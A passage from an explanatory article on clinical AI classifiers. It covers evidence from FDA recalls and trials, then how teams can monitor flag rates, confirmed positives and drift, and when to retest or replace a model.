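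*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was smaller after the researchers accounted for other characteristics. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

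Physical equipment was more strongly associated with recall than missing evidence was. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner has more parts that can fail than a program does, and some of those failures are unrelated to its classifier. The two studies also aren't independent, because both used the FDA's list of AI devices and covered many of the same products.

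Even a recall for a diagnostic error is weak evidence of how often a classifier is wrong. Somebody first has to notice the problem, and a missed cancer may look like one that developed later. If a classifier misses 10% of positives, as expected, there is no fault to report. Widely used devices give people more chances to notice a fault, and companies that monitor their products closely may recall more of them. Companies can also correct a fault with a software update that they don't label as a recall, and Lee and colleagues did not count these updates.

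A lack of recalls is therefore weak evidence that a device works well, and there is often little other public evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of those devices to registered trials. They relied on links in FDA summaries, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance. The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to cover most devices.

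### What to monitor and when to test again

A team can start monitoring with a control chart, a method from manufacturing that plots a measurement over time and marks the range expected from chance. If the invented classifier handles 10,000 cases a day at a base rate of 0.5%, it should raise about 543 flags a day. With only chance variation, the count would stay between about 475 and 610 on nearly every day. If a new kind of harmless case doubled the false-positive rate, the count would jump to about 1,040, and the team would notice at once.

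The team would not see a serious loss of sensitivity on the chart, because most flags are false alarms. The number of flags that reviewers confirm as positive is much more informative. If the classifier began to catch only 45% of positives, this number would fall from about 315 a week to about 158, far too large a drop to be due to chance. The team would still have to find out whether the classifier had deteriorated or positives had become rarer.

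| What to monitor | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | More false alarms, a new base rate or a technical fault |
| Confirmed positives per week | Lower sensitivity or a new base rate |
| Precision among reviewed flags | A new kind of negative, or a new base rate |
| Positives in a random sample of unflagged cases | More misses, or a higher base rate |
| Detection of a fixed set of known positives | A fault in the classifier or the way it receives cases |
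| Missing or unreadable inputs | A change in equipment or record-keeping |

Running a fixed set of known positives through the live system each day would quickly expose a fault like the wrong file format in the kidney study. This check can't detect changes in real positives, because the test cases stay the same. The team should also break down its figures by site, group and dangerous subtype wherever there are enough cases.

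AUROC is a poor measure to monitor alone. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on 2016–2017 data to the next six years of emergency patients. Average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the training data. But the hospital would have used the predictions to plan beds, and the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of this increase arises because a model's total predictions usually fit its own training data closely. Even so, someone who monitored only AUROC would have seen no reason to intervene.

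Some outcomes arrive too late to serve as a warning. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring a related outcome that comes sooner, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A sudden change in accuracy on the earlier outcome is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that predictions of the later one have become worse.

A team should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Some changes justify one even if every chart looks normal:

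- a new version of the classifier, or of any model or equipment that supplies its inputs
- a new site, language or group of users
- a new definition of what counts as positive
- a serious miss, or a newly discovered way of avoiding detection
- a measurement outside its control limits that nobody can explain

Retesting on a regular schedule is also sensible, because gradual changes may never cross a limit. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has a usually unstated expiry date, because patients, treatments and measurements keep changing. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

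Before a team replaces a classifier, it can run the new version alongside the old one on the same cases without acting on the new version's output. Reviewers should label a random sample of the cases that only the new version flags and another of those that only the old one flags. If they review only the old version's flags, as usual, they will not see the positives that only the new version finds. Positives that both versions miss will still turn up only through random review or later events.
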